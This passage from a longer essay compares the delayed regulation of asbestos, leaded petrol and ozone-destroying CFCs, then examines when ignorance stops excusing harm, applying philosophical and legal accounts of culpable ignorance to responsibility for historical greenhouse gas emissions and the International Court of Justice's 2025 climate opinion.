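In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that long-serving workers at the Turner Brothers asbestos factory in Rochdale had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The company had asked him to do the study, but its directors tried to suppress the result. In 1960 doctors in South Africa published 47 cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, and traced all but two to asbestos. Some victims' only exposure had been playing on waste dumps as children. A few months of exposure seemed to be enough. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma.

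Asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear, which gave manufacturers a lasting defence. When workers fell ill, a company could reply that past dust levels were to blame and that its factories were now much cleaner. Nobody could test whether the new levels were safe for decades, and by then the factories were cleaner still, so the company could give the same reply. Gee and Greenberg call this problem the "latency lacuna". People also took comfort from healthy survivors. When Gee visited asbestos plants in the 1980s, workers told him about pensioners who had spent decades there and still came to the annual party, a group that excluded anyone who had died of asbestos disease.

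There were also better arguments for asbestos. It insulated buildings against fire, and *The Lancet* argued in 1967 that it could save more lives than it endangered. But the journal offered little evidence that asbestos was irreplaceable, and many American oil refineries had used mineral wool for insulation since the 1940s and 1950s.

Britain tightened its rules in 1969 but still took no account of cancer. The next big change followed a 1982 television documentary about Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old with mesothelioma who had worked at an asbestos plant for a few months. Doll called the programme unscientific and emotional, but the government responded to it by carrying out the recommendations of an inquiry that had reported three years earlier, and then lowered the exposure limits again. France banned all asbestos in 1997 and Britain in 1999. Canada, a major producer, challenged the French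 ban at the World Trade Organization and lost.

The best estimate of the harm caused by delay comes from the Netherlands, which banned asbestos in 1993. According to a study for Greenpeace Netherlands, a ban in 1965 would have spared about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims and saved 41 billion of 67 billion guilders. Greenpeace is a campaign group, but 1965 is a reasonable starting date because most experts had accepted the link between asbestos and mesothelioma by then. Some people were first exposed to asbestos after that date. One British surgeon breathed the dust in tunnels under a London hospital, where he trained at some time between 1966 and 1973. He died of mesothelioma at 47, and his family received £1.15 million in compensation in 2000.

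Thomas Legge, a former chief medical inspector of factories, wrote in a book published in 1934 that opportunities to prevent asbestos disease "were badly missed". He added that he was looking back with present knowledge. Yet in 1932 he had advised Britain's trade union federation that it could pay a small fee to get rid of an investigator who had just reported cancer in three asbestos workers. In the 1970s a parliamentary ombudsman strongly criticised the factory inspectors for failing to enforce the 1931 asbestos rules at one Yorkshire plant.

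### Leaded petrol

In December 1921 chemists at General Motors discovered that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. In October 1922 a chemistry professor, William Mansfield Clark, warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang over busy streets and threaten public health. The surgeon general asked the chairman of General Motors whether the company had considered this. Thomas Midgley, a chemist at the company, replied that it had, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

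In October 1924, five men who made the lead additive for petrol at a New Jersey refinery died within about a week, after hallucinations and violent fits. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of the additive. The day after the fifth death, the US Bureau of Mines published animal experiments, funded by General Motors, that found little danger to the public. Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that the bureau had agreed to send drafts for approval to the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, and to write "ethyl" instead of "lead".

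On 20 May 1925 the surgeon general brought critics and makers of leaded petrol together in Washington. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. David Edsall, the dean of Harvard Medical School, said the hazard was already clear and that only long and careful study could show the product to be safe. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God". Industry representatives argued that nobody had shown any harm to the public and that the workers who died had been careless.

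They also said there was no alternative. Kovarik (2005) searched the companies' papers and concluded in *ETHYL* that this was untrue. Midgley had written in 1922 that alcohol was the fuel of the future, and a Commerce Department report printed a week before the conference noted that two dozen countries were routinely blending it with petrol. Its likely cost in America is less clear. Midgley had once mentioned two dollars a gallon for alcohol made from farm waste, while the Ford Motor Company told the surgeon general's expert committee that it cost 10 to 20 cents. The organisers had expected to discuss substitutes over several days, but the conference ended after one.

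Ethyl suspended sales while the committee investigated. The committee studied 252 people over seven months and concluded in January 1926 that there were "no good grounds" for a ban. But it also wrote that longer exposure might still cause poisoning or chronic disease, and that the government must continue the research. The government did not continue it, and for the next 40 years Ethyl and General Motors paid for all studies of the additive.

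Robert Kehoe, a university professor and Ethyl's medical director, did most of this work. He compared men who handled the additive with other men at the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that the lead must be natural and harmless. Critics pointed out that the whole plant was contaminated. Kehoe then tested farmers in a remote Mexican village, found lead there too, and took this as proof that he was right.

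Clair Patterson, a geochemist, discovered the mistake while trying to measure the age of the earth. Lead from the air, clothes and even his own hair kept contaminating his samples. In a 1965 article, he argued that people were carrying far more lead than was natural and that it was probably harming them. Kehoe reviewed the article for the journal and recommended publishing it because he thought it so bad that scientists should face and demolish it. Patterson soon lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the oil industry, and trustees of his university asked his department to dismiss him. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, presents the two men as representatives of opposite sides in an 80-year contest.

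General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, announced in 1970 that it would fit catalytic converters to its cars to meet new limits on exhaust fumes. Lead ruins the converters. The EPA also limited lead in petrol on health grounds in 1973, partly because it feared that somebody might invent a converter that tolerated lead, according to the Oxford Lead Symposium. Ethyl sued and won in 1974, but the full appeals court reversed that ruling in 1976 and held that the EPA could act before anyone had proved harm. In 1979 Needleman and colleagues reported that children with more lead in their milk teeth had lower IQs. Scientists and lawyers linked to the industry accused Needleman of misconduct, but two official reviews cleared him. By 1986 American petrol contained 98% less lead than in 1970, and the United States banned the remaining leaded petrol for cars from 1996.

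Germany moved faster, limiting lead in petrol in 1972 and again in 1976 at little cost to its economy. Britain was slower. In the 1980s its government asked an expert panel whether the evidence proved that lead was doing children obvious harm, a standard under which even a strong suspicion would not count. But when a royal commission recommended lead-free petrol in 1983, the government agreed within half an hour. A well-funded campaign had won over the public, and an election was near.

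Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in July 2021. According to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), ending its use prevents 1.2 million early deaths and saves $2.45 trillion every year. Dawn's *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings* attributes the savings figure to a 2010 study, so that figure cannot measure the effect of Algeria's decision alone. *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that more than 170 million living Americans had high exposure to lead as young children. Duke University's *Lead Exposure in Last Century Shrank IQ Scores of Half of Americans* puts their combined loss at 824 million IQ points.

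These totals cover all the harm from leaded petrol. The net harm from delay was somewhat smaller, because even a prompt ban would have come after some exposure and a substitute would have had costs of its own. The World Bank estimated in 1996 that the savings in health care were worth more than ten times the cost of switching. At that ratio, switching would have been worthwhile even with only a 10% chance that the critics were right. The ratio may have been different in 1925, but the warnings from Yale and Harvard justified putting that chance well above 10%.

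### Ozone-destroying gases

Midgley also invented chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. They seemed unusually safe because they hardly react with anything. In 1974 two chemists in California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, explained that this also lets the gases last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light, and one chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

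Paul Crutzen and others had already warned that nitrogen from human activities could damage the ozone layer, according to IGSD's *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021), but nobody suspected CFCs before 1974. The European Environment Agency treats this as a case of real ignorance, meaning that nobody had even considered the harm possible.

Molina and Rowland had a theory and laboratory chemistry, but no measurements of lost ozone. DuPont, the largest producer, said it would stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they were harmful, and argued that the evidence so far did not show this. The United States nevertheless banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar limits. CFC use continued in refrigerators and elsewhere, and governments did not agree on common international limits for almost a decade.

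In 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. No model had predicted such a hole, and the Survey describes the discovery as essentially lucky, since the measurements had another purpose. In September 1987, before scientists had established what caused the hole, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required wealthy countries to halve their use of CFCs. DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop producing CFCs, and in 1990 governments strengthened the treaty to require a full phase-out, which wealthy countries largely completed by 1996.

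CHE (2013), citing UN figures, credits action from 1987 with preventing 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract. CFCs trap heat, as the climate scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan warned in 1975, so the phase-out also slowed global warming. Estimates of the harm from not acting earlier are harder to find, but Mégie (2006) argues that stricter measures at an earlier date would have prevented the problem, or reduced it sooner, at fairly modest extra cost.

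Later writers mostly praise the response. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (2021) calls the protocol arguably the most successful environmental treaty in history, and its subtitle includes the phrase "A Case Study of an Immediate Global Response". "Immediate" overstates the speed of a response that took thirteen years. Farman was less impressed, and in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* he put the escape down to "good fortune rather than good judgement".

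### How long each response took

In the table, a partial action is one that covered only some uses or places, or that soon lapsed. Effective action marks when binding rules either banned the product outright or began a decline that nearly eliminated its use.

| Hazard | First credible warning | First partial action | Effective action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos (Britain) | 1898 | 1931, dust rules (33 years) | 1999, ban (101 years) |
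| Leaded petrol (United States) | 1922 | 1924, local bans, soon lifted (2 years) | 1976, court upholds limits (54 years) |
| CFCs (worldwide) | 1974 | 1978, US aerosol ban (4 years) | 1987, Montreal Protocol (13 years) |

The length of each interval depends on the warning and the end point chosen. Deane's report justified better ventilation and a study of workers' health, but probably not a ban, because nobody yet knew that asbestos caused cancer. Britain banned asbestos 44 years after Doll's study in 1955. If the last column showed when each product had almost gone from use, the interval would be 64 years for leaded petrol and 22 for CFCs in wealthy countries. CFCs would still have the shortest interval, but it would be about a third as long as leaded petrol's, rather than about a quarter.

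### Why the ozone response was faster

Cheap substitutes made the early bans on CFCs in aerosols easier, because manufacturers could switch to other propellants at little cost. Asbestos and leaded petrol also had substitutes, so a more important difference may be who expected to profit from them. The large chemical companies that made CFCs could hope to sell the replacements. Needleman recalled a man from DuPont telling him over dinner that the company would not spend $100 million on a safer petrol additive because its economists expected petrol sales to level off. His account may be unreliable, since it is one person's memory of a dinner with a lot of wine, but it fits the behaviour of General Motors, which defended lead while it owned part of Ethyl and accepted unleaded petrol after selling its share.

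The treaty on ozone-destroying gases was also easier to negotiate because governments had to win over only a handful of producers. Asbestos was harder to control because mines in several countries supplied it for more than a hundred products. But while a small industry can change course quickly once its companies want to, it can also resist for a long time. Even fewer companies made tetraethyl lead, and they used their position to dominate the research.

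The ozone hole gave people something to see, and visible harm seems to have sped up action in all three cases. Cities banned leaded petrol within weeks of the refinery deaths, and the British government tightened its asbestos rules soon after millions of people could watch Alice Jefferson on television. The effect of the refinery deaths did not last, because the industry persuaded officials that drivers faced a different and much smaller risk than workers. It was harder to argue that ozone loss put some people at much less risk than others, because ozone protects everyone. Still, a visible sign was not essential, since the American aerosol ban came seven years before anyone reported the hole.

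The date of the warning probably also mattered. When Molina and Rowland published their theory, the EPA was four years old and the public was used to hearing about pollution. Deane and Henderson had no such agency. Patterson published his article on lead in 1965, and the court upheld the limits eleven years later, slightly faster than the response to CFCs. The ozone response may therefore have been quick as much because it began in the 1970s as because it concerned CFCs.

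### The twelve lessons

The European Environment Agency's editors drew twelve lessons from their first volume, most of which bear on these three hazards. They advise regulators to allow for harms that nobody has thought of, pay for long-term monitoring, look for blind spots in the science and break down barriers between disciplines. Because Patterson came from another field, he found what specialists in lead poisoning had missed. The editors also advise regulators to find out how people use a product in real conditions, which British regulators did not do for insulation workers when they wrote the 1931 rules.

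The editors also want regulators to examine a product's claimed benefits as closely as its risks and to compare it with alternatives, which the 1925 conference failed to do. They recommend using the knowledge of ordinary people, such as Murray's patient, and considering the values of different social groups. Regulators should stay independent of the companies they regulate and remove obstacles within their own institutions. They should also avoid "paralysis by analysis" by acting when there are reasonable grounds for concern.

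The last lesson is the hardest to apply because people disagree about what counts as reasonable grounds. The editors list several possible standards of proof, from a scientifically based suspicion to proof beyond reasonable doubt, and leave the choice to whoever makes the decision. They are more specific about which products deserve caution. CFCs were new, lasted a long time and spread everywhere, so anyone could have predicted that any harm they caused would last for many years. Caution towards all such products would also restrict some harmless substances. Gee and Greenberg accept that more precaution would mean more needless restrictions, but argue from the asbestos case that society would still gain overall.

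### How later judges described those who waited

People looking back have judged the delays over asbestos and leaded petrol much more harshly than the delay over CFCs. The reason might be the length of the delay, the size of the harm or evidence that companies hid what they knew. Three chosen cases can illustrate these explanations but not prove them, especially since the explanations overlap here. Asbestos and leaded petrol both involved long delays, enormous harm and evidence of concealment. With CFCs, the delay was shorter, action prevented most of the damage, and the argument took place largely in public.

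Comparing people within a single case is more useful, because they share the same delay and the same harm. In his history of leaded petrol, Kovarik accuses the executives who denied that alternatives existed of "deceit" and of choosing "profitable poison". He is milder about the experts of 1926, who approved the product after a hasty study but said openly that they might be wrong. Judgments of the Public Health Service fall between these two. Patterson told the US Senate in 1966 that health agencies were violating their duties when they investigated hazards together with industry, but he did not accuse them of lying.

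With asbestos, too, the ombudsman faulted the factory inspectors for neglect, while lawsuits showed the difference between what the companies said about asbestos and what they did. A former director of Johns Manville, then the world's largest asbestos company, conceded that research, insistent warnings and serious dust control could have saved lives, and probably the company. It filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of the claims against it. But bankruptcy is a poor measure of blame, because total compensation depends mainly on how many people fell ill.

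The reputation of leaded petrol also changed long after the delay and most of the harm. For decades American historians treated its invention as a triumph, and as late as 1996 a magazine article on the head of research at General Motors mentioned the refinery deaths only as a small setback. Even the judges who upheld the EPA's limits in 1976 wrote that people had only recently begun to appreciate such dangers. According to Kovarik, none of the lawyers in the case knew about the debate of the 1920s. The judges might have written differently if they had read Henderson's prediction. *Lead in petrol* (1990), an article in a World Health Organization journal, called leaded petrol "the mistake of the XXth century" and noted that experts had warned against it. Kovarik's later, harsher verdict relied on company papers, some of which had come to light through an antitrust suit.

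## Ignorance as an excuse, and the date on which it ends

The experts who approved leaded petrol in 1926 did not know it was poisoning the public. Most people would agree that such ignorance can be an excuse. It is harder to say which kinds of ignorance count, and when a government or company can no longer plead ignorance. Philosophers and lawyers have argued about this most over greenhouse gases, because who pays for much of the damage could depend on the date the excuse ended.

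### Kinds of ignorance

*Ignorance as an excuse, formally* (2025) summarises an account by the philosopher Rik Peels, who sorts ignorance partly by what the ignorant person thinks. Someone who has never considered a danger is in what Peels calls deep ignorance. Others have considered the danger and either wrongly concluded that it does not exist or reached no view. Peels argues that deep ignorance and mistaken disbelief can excuse a person fully. Having no settled view is at best a partial excuse, since an undecided person knows that the danger may be real.

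Manufacturers of CFCs were in deep ignorance of the danger to the ozone layer until 1974. A warning ends deep ignorance in anyone who hears it. Many officials who receive one reach no firm view and ask for more research. On Peels's account, they are then partly to blame if they wrongly let the hazard continue. But in the invented town, a council that saw only a 5% chance of poisoned wells was right not to pay for sealing the factory site, so it needs no excuse.

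Peels's account seems to have the awkward consequence that a council that dismisses the engineer as a crank could be fully excused, while a council that keeps an open mind is only partly excused. To avoid rewarding closed minds, one has to ask how the council arrived at its belief.

### Failures to find out

Holly Smith took up that problem in "Culpable Ignorance" (1983). In her main example, a doctor treats a premature baby with a high concentration of oxygen, which damages the baby's eyes. A recent medical journal had explained the danger, but the doctor had not read it. Smith separates the earlier failure that left the doctor ignorant from the wrong the doctor later committed without realising it. The earlier failure can be failing to read or investigate, failing to draw an obvious conclusion, or doing something that keeps information from arriving.

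The doctor is clearly to blame for not keeping up with the journals, but Smith asks whether the doctor is also to blame for the injury. While treating the baby, the doctor meant well and did what seemed best. Another doctor who was just as lazy, but who never had such a patient, would have had the same motives and harmed nobody. If blame depends only on motives, the two doctors are equally to blame, so blaming the first one more means accepting that blame depends partly on luck.

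Ignorance is harder to judge as an excuse when harm develops slowly, because the person who failed to inquire may have retired long before anyone makes a decision in ignorance. In 1917, Britain's Factory Department found too little evidence to act on asbestos, partly because nobody had made the comparison of death rates that Lucy Deane suggested in 1898. The officials of 1917 were culpably ignorant only if they could have ordered that comparison themselves. They probably could have, since the study that settled the matter a decade later needed only 363 workers.

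Michael Zimmerman, in "Moral Responsibility and Ignorance" (1997), and Gideon Rosen, in "Skepticism about Moral Responsibility" (2004), argue that culpable ignorance is much rarer than people suppose. According to their argument, an official who lets a factory fill with dust because he does not know that he should stop it is to blame only if he is to blame for not knowing. He is to blame for not knowing only if he earlier failed to inquire and is to blame for that failure. But he may not have realised that he ought to inquire, in which case he must be to blame for that ignorance too. He is therefore to blame only if at some point he knowingly did wrong. Rosen adds that outsiders can rarely tell whether this happened, so they should rarely be confident that anybody is to blame.

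William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that people can be to blame for ignorance they could reasonably have avoided, even if they never saw avoiding it as a duty. He means ignorance that comes from faults such as arrogance, laziness or a dismissive attitude. Suppose an official ignored a report on asbestos because a woman had written it. FitzPatrick could blame him even if he sincerely saw nothing to investigate. Rosen would ask how anyone could fairly demand that he investigate when he saw no reason to.

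Courts and ordinary people mostly side with FitzPatrick. If Rosen is right, much of the later blame for slow-onset harms is unjustified, however early the first warning came. But company papers sometimes contain the kind of evidence Rosen thinks outsiders usually lack. The directors of Turner Brothers tried to suppress Doll's finding that their long-serving workers were getting lung cancer, which suggests they understood it. They may still have told themselves that protecting the company was right, in which case Rosen's argument would apply to them too.

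### Negligence, recklessness and wilful ignorance

The law distinguishes degrees of awareness. Under the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code of 1962, a template for state criminal laws, a person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if they are unaware of such a risk but should have noticed it. Wilful ignorance is close to knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court applied it to a company that had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The court treated the company as if it had known of the rival's patent, because it had believed that a patent very probably existed and had deliberately avoided finding out.

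A town council that files the engineer's report unread is negligent. If the councillors read it, think she may well be right, and do nothing about the site because an election is near, they are reckless. If they cancel a test of the wells because they expect a bad result, they are wilfully ignorant.

A credible warning can therefore turn negligence into recklessness, even before anyone repeats it. It also weakens the sceptical argument of Zimmerman and Rosen, who doubt that people are to blame for risks they never noticed, because a reckless person has noticed the risk. Recklessness also requires that the risk be unjustifiable, so the council that saw only a 5% chance of poisoned wells was not reckless in leaving the site alone.

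### The excusable ignorance objection

A widely held principle, "polluter pays", requires those who emitted greenhouse gases to bear the costs in proportion to their emissions. The usual objection is that for most of the industrial age emitters did not know they were doing any harm. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. Before a certain date, emitters did not know that their emissions would do serious harm.
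2. Nobody could reasonably have expected them to know.
3. People who could not have known about a harm are not to blame for causing it.
4. People who are not to blame for a harm should not have to pay for it.
5. States today owe money for their predecessors' emissions only if those predecessors would have owed it themselves.

It follows that states today owe nothing on account of emissions before that date.

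Kingston, in *Climate justice and temporally remote emissions*, defends the objection with the example of a walker who spits an orange pip off a mountain path and sets off a rockslide. Nothing suggested that the slope was unstable, so nobody would hold the walker morally responsible for the damage. Other philosophers think it would be unfair even to make the walker pay for it. Simon Caney calls such a demand on past emitters "extremely harsh", according to Butt's *Historical Emissions* (2016), and Rudolf Schüssler compares it to making a clan pay for the acts of its members.

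A great deal of money depends on the date. When Kingston wrote in 2014, more than half of all carbon dioxide from fossil fuels had been emitted before 1990, about 80% of that by people in developed countries. The pre-1990 share has fallen as emissions have continued, but pre-1990 emissions still include most of what the early industrial countries emitted during their rise. With an earlier date, those countries would owe a larger share of the bill.

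Most of the debate about ignorance concerns the second and fourth steps. The fifth step is separately controversial because many of the emitters are dead.

### From 1896 to 1990

Awareness of the danger of climate change grew in stages. In *Moral Responsibility for Climate Change Loss and Damage* (2020), García-Portela objects to the idea that a "sudden realization" came in 1990 and that nobody could have suspected anything before then. The International Court of Justice's advisory opinion *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025) also recounts how official knowledge developed.

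| Date | Finding | Who knew | How firm it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1896 | Svante Arrhenius calculated that more carbon dioxide would warm the earth | A few scientists | One calculation, which other physicists disputed |
| 1938 | Guy Callendar reported that temperature and carbon dioxide had risen together | Specialists | Suggestive measurements |
| 1965 | Science advisers told President Johnson that carbon dioxide might change the climate markedly by 2000 | The US government | A serious possibility |
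| 1979 | The First World Climate Conference linked carbon dioxide to gradual warming | Climate experts and the UN's weather agency | "Plausible" |
| 1985 | Scientists from 29 countries, meeting at Villach in Austria, expected greenhouse gases to be the main cause of climate change over the next century | Scientists and UN agencies | "Likely" |
| 1988 | The UN General Assembly noted that greenhouse gases could warm the planet, and endorsed the creation of the IPCC | Every UN member | "Emerging evidence" |
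| 1990 | The IPCC's first report found that human emissions were substantially increasing greenhouse gases in the air | Governments generally | "Certain" |

The year 1896 is too early to set as the date when ignorance stopped being an excuse. Arrhenius predicted warming that year, but he did not warn of harm. He expected the change to be slow, and in a later popular book he welcomed the prospect of a milder climate. Callendar also thought warming would do good, partly by holding back the next ice age, so a politician who had read both men would have had little reason to limit the burning of coal.

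The evidence was stronger in 1965, but it is easy to overstate. García-Portela quotes a message in which President Johnson told Congress about "a steady increase in carbon dioxide from the burning of fossil fuels". That passage was about air pollution in general and did not mention warming. Johnson's science advisers did mention warming later that year, and wrote that the resulting changes could harm people. However, they discussed spreading reflective particles over the oceans as a remedy and did not propose burning less fuel. It is hard to call other people negligent for not seeing a need to burn less fuel when the president's own experts did not propose it.

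The date many philosophers choose, 1990, looks too late. In its report that year, the IPCC was certain that greenhouse gases were building up but much less sure how much damage they would do. The main scientific estimate had also barely changed since 1979, when a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, under the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees. The IPCC gave the same range. Its report was important because governments had taken part in reviewing the science and could hardly disown the result.

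That last point also supports a slightly earlier date, in the second half of the 1980s. After the General Assembly expressed concern about global warming in December 1988, no member state could claim that it had never heard of the risk. Kingston does not settle on a date, but he notes that scientists were holding major meetings on human influence over the climate as early as 1970. He adds that any date must be a crude approximation, since people did not all learn of the danger at once. Governments that employed climate scientists lost the excuse sooner than private individuals did.

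### Different dates for different duties

People who look for a single date also overlook that some actions require much more evidence than others. Suppose that in 1970, ten years before the engineer's warning, a strange smell near the town's factory had indicated a 2% chance of poisoned wells. Sealing the site would have cost 10 million to prevent an expected harm of 2 million, so the council would have been right not to do it. But suppose a survey costing 100,000 would have shown by 1980 whether the wells were in danger. If they were, the council could then have sealed the site and saved 90 million after the cost of sealing it. If the council would otherwise never have acted, the survey's expected benefit was 2% of 90 million, or 1.8 million, which is eighteen times what it cost.

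The 1970 council therefore has a good defence for not sealing the site but a poor one for not ordering the survey. If it skipped the survey and a later council left the site alone out of ignorance, the case has the same structure as Smith's example of the doctor.

The same reasoning suggests that, for the climate, the duty to investigate came first. By 1965 the US government had enough evidence to justify a large research programme. It did fund some research, including measurements of carbon dioxide in Hawaii that had begun in 1958. The duty to take cheap precautions came next. At Villach in 1985, the scientists pointed out that burning less coal and oil to reduce acid rain would also reduce greenhouse gases, and that cutting CFCs to protect the ozone layer would also slow warming. When a measure is already worth taking for other reasons, even a small chance of dangerous warming adds to the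 case for it. Only the expensive step of replacing fossil fuels throughout an economy required evidence as strong as governments had by the end of the 1980s.

### Whether earlier emitters should have known

Alexa Zellentin argues that even nineteenth-century industrialists were not innocent. According to Butt, she holds that they had some indication of environmental dangers. She thinks they could have been expected to know that they were starting something they did not fully control, with effects nobody could foresee. García-Portela adds that the local damage from pollution was well known from the beginning of the Industrial Revolution.

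If this argument were right, inventors would hardly ever have ignorance as an excuse, because nearly every new technology has effects that nobody can fully foresee. Smoke is also a different harm from warming. At the Sawston tannery, anyone could have foreseen that the fumes from a large spill might overcome a worker, but the House of Lords found that nobody could have foreseen the pollution of a distant borehole. Zellentin's point is stronger against the governments of the 1960s and later, which had heard about the particular danger that came about.

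Emitters from those decades sometimes have another defence, that no law restricted greenhouse gases at the time. This does not answer a charge of recklessness, which means running a known risk without sufficient reason, whether or not a rule covers the specific hazard. A government that kept burning coal in 1985 because its people needed heat and electricity may have had such a reason. It would be harder to excuse one that understood the risk and still refused measures that would have saved money or reduced acid rain.

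### Paying without being to blame

Several philosophers accept that early emitters were innocent but deny that this settles who should pay. Henry Shue argued in "Global Environment and International Inequality" (1999) that punishing people for effects they could not have foreseen would be unfair, but that making them bear the cost is not punishment. Someone has to bear it, and the people who caused the damage and gained from doing so have a weaker claim to be spared than its victims. Zellentin similarly holds that people who infringe others' rights may owe them a remedy even when nobody is to blame.

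As Butt explains David Miller's terms, a person has remedial responsibility if it falls to them to put a bad situation right. Moral responsibility is one possible reason for this, but Miller lists five others. The person may merely have caused the situation, or may have outcome responsibility, meaning that it is fair to credit or debit them with the result. A clumsy gardener has outcome responsibility for ugly flowerbeds, though nobody would condemn the gardener morally. The person may also have benefited, be able to help, or belong to the same community as the victims. Miller offers no formula for weighing these reasons and relies on intuition about each case.

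Kingston rejects the appeal to strict liability, which holds people responsible even if they were not careless. He argues that the law mostly applies it to dangerous or unusual activities, whereas everyone burned coal, and that nobody had told the early emitters they would be liable for the results. But American hazardous waste law does not fit this description very well, since it applies retroactively and covers much waste from ordinary industry. This shows that such liability is possible, though not that it is fair. Kingston also suspects that the main reasons for strict liability are practical, such as the difficulty of proving fault, and do not apply to climate change.

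The two sides are closer in practice than they seem. Kingston agrees that the cost of old emissions should not fall on poor people in the tropics, and he prefers to divide it by ability to pay. Early industrial countries are mostly rich, so they would pay a large share under either rule. The rules give different results for countries that became rich recently and have few past emissions, and for early polluters that have since become poor.

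Butt himself defends a narrower claim. He accepts for the sake of argument that past emitters could not have known, but thinks they should still be liable if they would have done the same with full knowledge of the likely consequences, because their ignorance then made no practical difference. He suggests requiring proof of this beyond reasonable doubt, as in criminal trials, rather than certainty. He expects some readers to resent blaming people for what they might have done, and replies that he is assigning costs rather than blame.

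Governments' behaviour after 1990 gives Butt some support, since emissions kept rising even though everyone knew about the danger. But it is weaker evidence about 1900, when there was no good substitute for coal. The Victorians would very probably have gone on burning it whatever scientists told them, and they might have been right to continue, given what they would have lost by stopping. Butt's condition applies to actions that would have been wrong if the emitters had known about the danger, so he has to show both that they would have continued and that continuing would have been wrong.

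### Apologies and acknowledgement

Past emitters might owe more than money. García-Portela distinguishes two versions of the objection: that early emitters were not morally responsible at all, and that they should not have to pay. She thinks the second may be sound. She answers the first with Angela Smith's view that being morally responsible means being answerable, so that others can properly ask for a person's reasons and respond to how good they are.

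García-Portela argues that, on this view, historical emitters were responsible even if they were not culpable. They weighed, or should have weighed, the benefits of burning fossil fuels against an uncertain danger, and their choice has damaged their relations with the people it harmed. They therefore owe what she calls symbolic reparation for losses that money does not cover, such as damage to a community's self-respect, its control over its own culture or its trust in others.

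Her argument works better for 1965 than for 1850 because it needs emitters who had at least some reason to suspect a danger, and she finds them mainly in the twentieth century. It is also unclear why people who weighed their reasons properly should owe anything after explaining those reasons. One possible answer is that a driver who kills a child through no fault of his own would seem callous if he merely proved that he had been careful. Most people would expect him to go to the family and acknowledge what he had done. An apology is a much smaller burden than compensation, which makes it less unfair to ask of the innocent, but it is also worth much less to people losing their island to the sea.

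### ExxonMobil's forecasts

A company with better information than the public may lose the excuse of ignorance earlier. In 1977 James Black, a senior scientist at Exxon, told the company's management committee that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels would probably warm the planet. "Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections" (2023), by Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, checked the warming forecasts that scientists at Exxon and its successor ExxonMobil reported between 1977 and 2003. It found that 63% to 83% of them were accurate, depending on the scoring method. On average the company's scientists expected about 0.2 degrees of warming per decade, which is close to what happened. Yet for years company executives and advertisements stressed how uncertain the science was.

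It counts against the managers that their own experts had told them of a serious risk and that the company then gave the public a different impression. ExxonMobil denies that it misled anyone. Executives who had heard these briefings could not plead ignorance, even if the rest of the world could until 1990. The accuracy of the forecasts is not in itself a reason to blame the company, since nobody could know in 1982 that they would come true. Some also came from models that other scientists had published, so the company's knowledge was not entirely private.

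### The International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between states, had a chance to fix a date in its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025. The judges held unanimously that every state, including those that have not joined the climate treaties, has a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate. This duty requires due diligence, so a state is responsible if it fails to take all the measures within its power, but not merely because harm occurs. A state in breach may have to compensate the states it injures.

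The date matters because a state cannot breach an obligation that did not yet bind it. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–13 December 2024* (2024) reports that speakers at the December 2024 hearings disagreed about when knowledge of the harm had given rise to the duty. Völkerrechtsblog's *Timing the Environment in International Law* (2025) reports that large emitters, including the United States, Russia and Britain, wanted to start from the UN climate convention of 1992. Besides pleading ignorance, they argued that the climate treaties displaced the more general rules of international law, but the court rejected that argument.

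The judges did not choose a date. In paragraph 97 they recognised that it might depend on when there was "sufficient scientific understanding" of the causes and effects of climate change. But they left the matter to future cases about particular states, because they were not deciding whether any one state had broken the law. In paragraph 423 they also declined to decide when a breach occurs if it consists of many acts over a long period. Some states had argued that emissions over decades could amount to a single continuing or composite breach.

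The law scholar David Scott, writing for Völkerrechtsblog, looks for hints in where each court begins its history of the subject. The International Court of Justice starts with a General Assembly resolution from 1968, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea with one from 1988, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights with the year 1750, when human activity began to affect the climate. These starting points are weak clues about when ignorance ended, because the passages that the International Court of Justice quotes from the 1968 resolution mention air and water pollution but not warming, and nobody in 1750 knew that human activity was affecting the climate.

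In an individual opinion summarized by the International Court of Justice (2025), Judge Georg Nolte traces the duty to prevent environmental harm back to the 1940s. He thinks it could not have applied to greenhouse gases until people generally understood the risk, in the second half of the 1980s. This would limit the emissions for which a state might owe compensation. Nolte also doubts that a failure of due diligence can easily be converted into a quantity of emissions, since scientists can measure how much each state emitted but not how much of it was wrongful.

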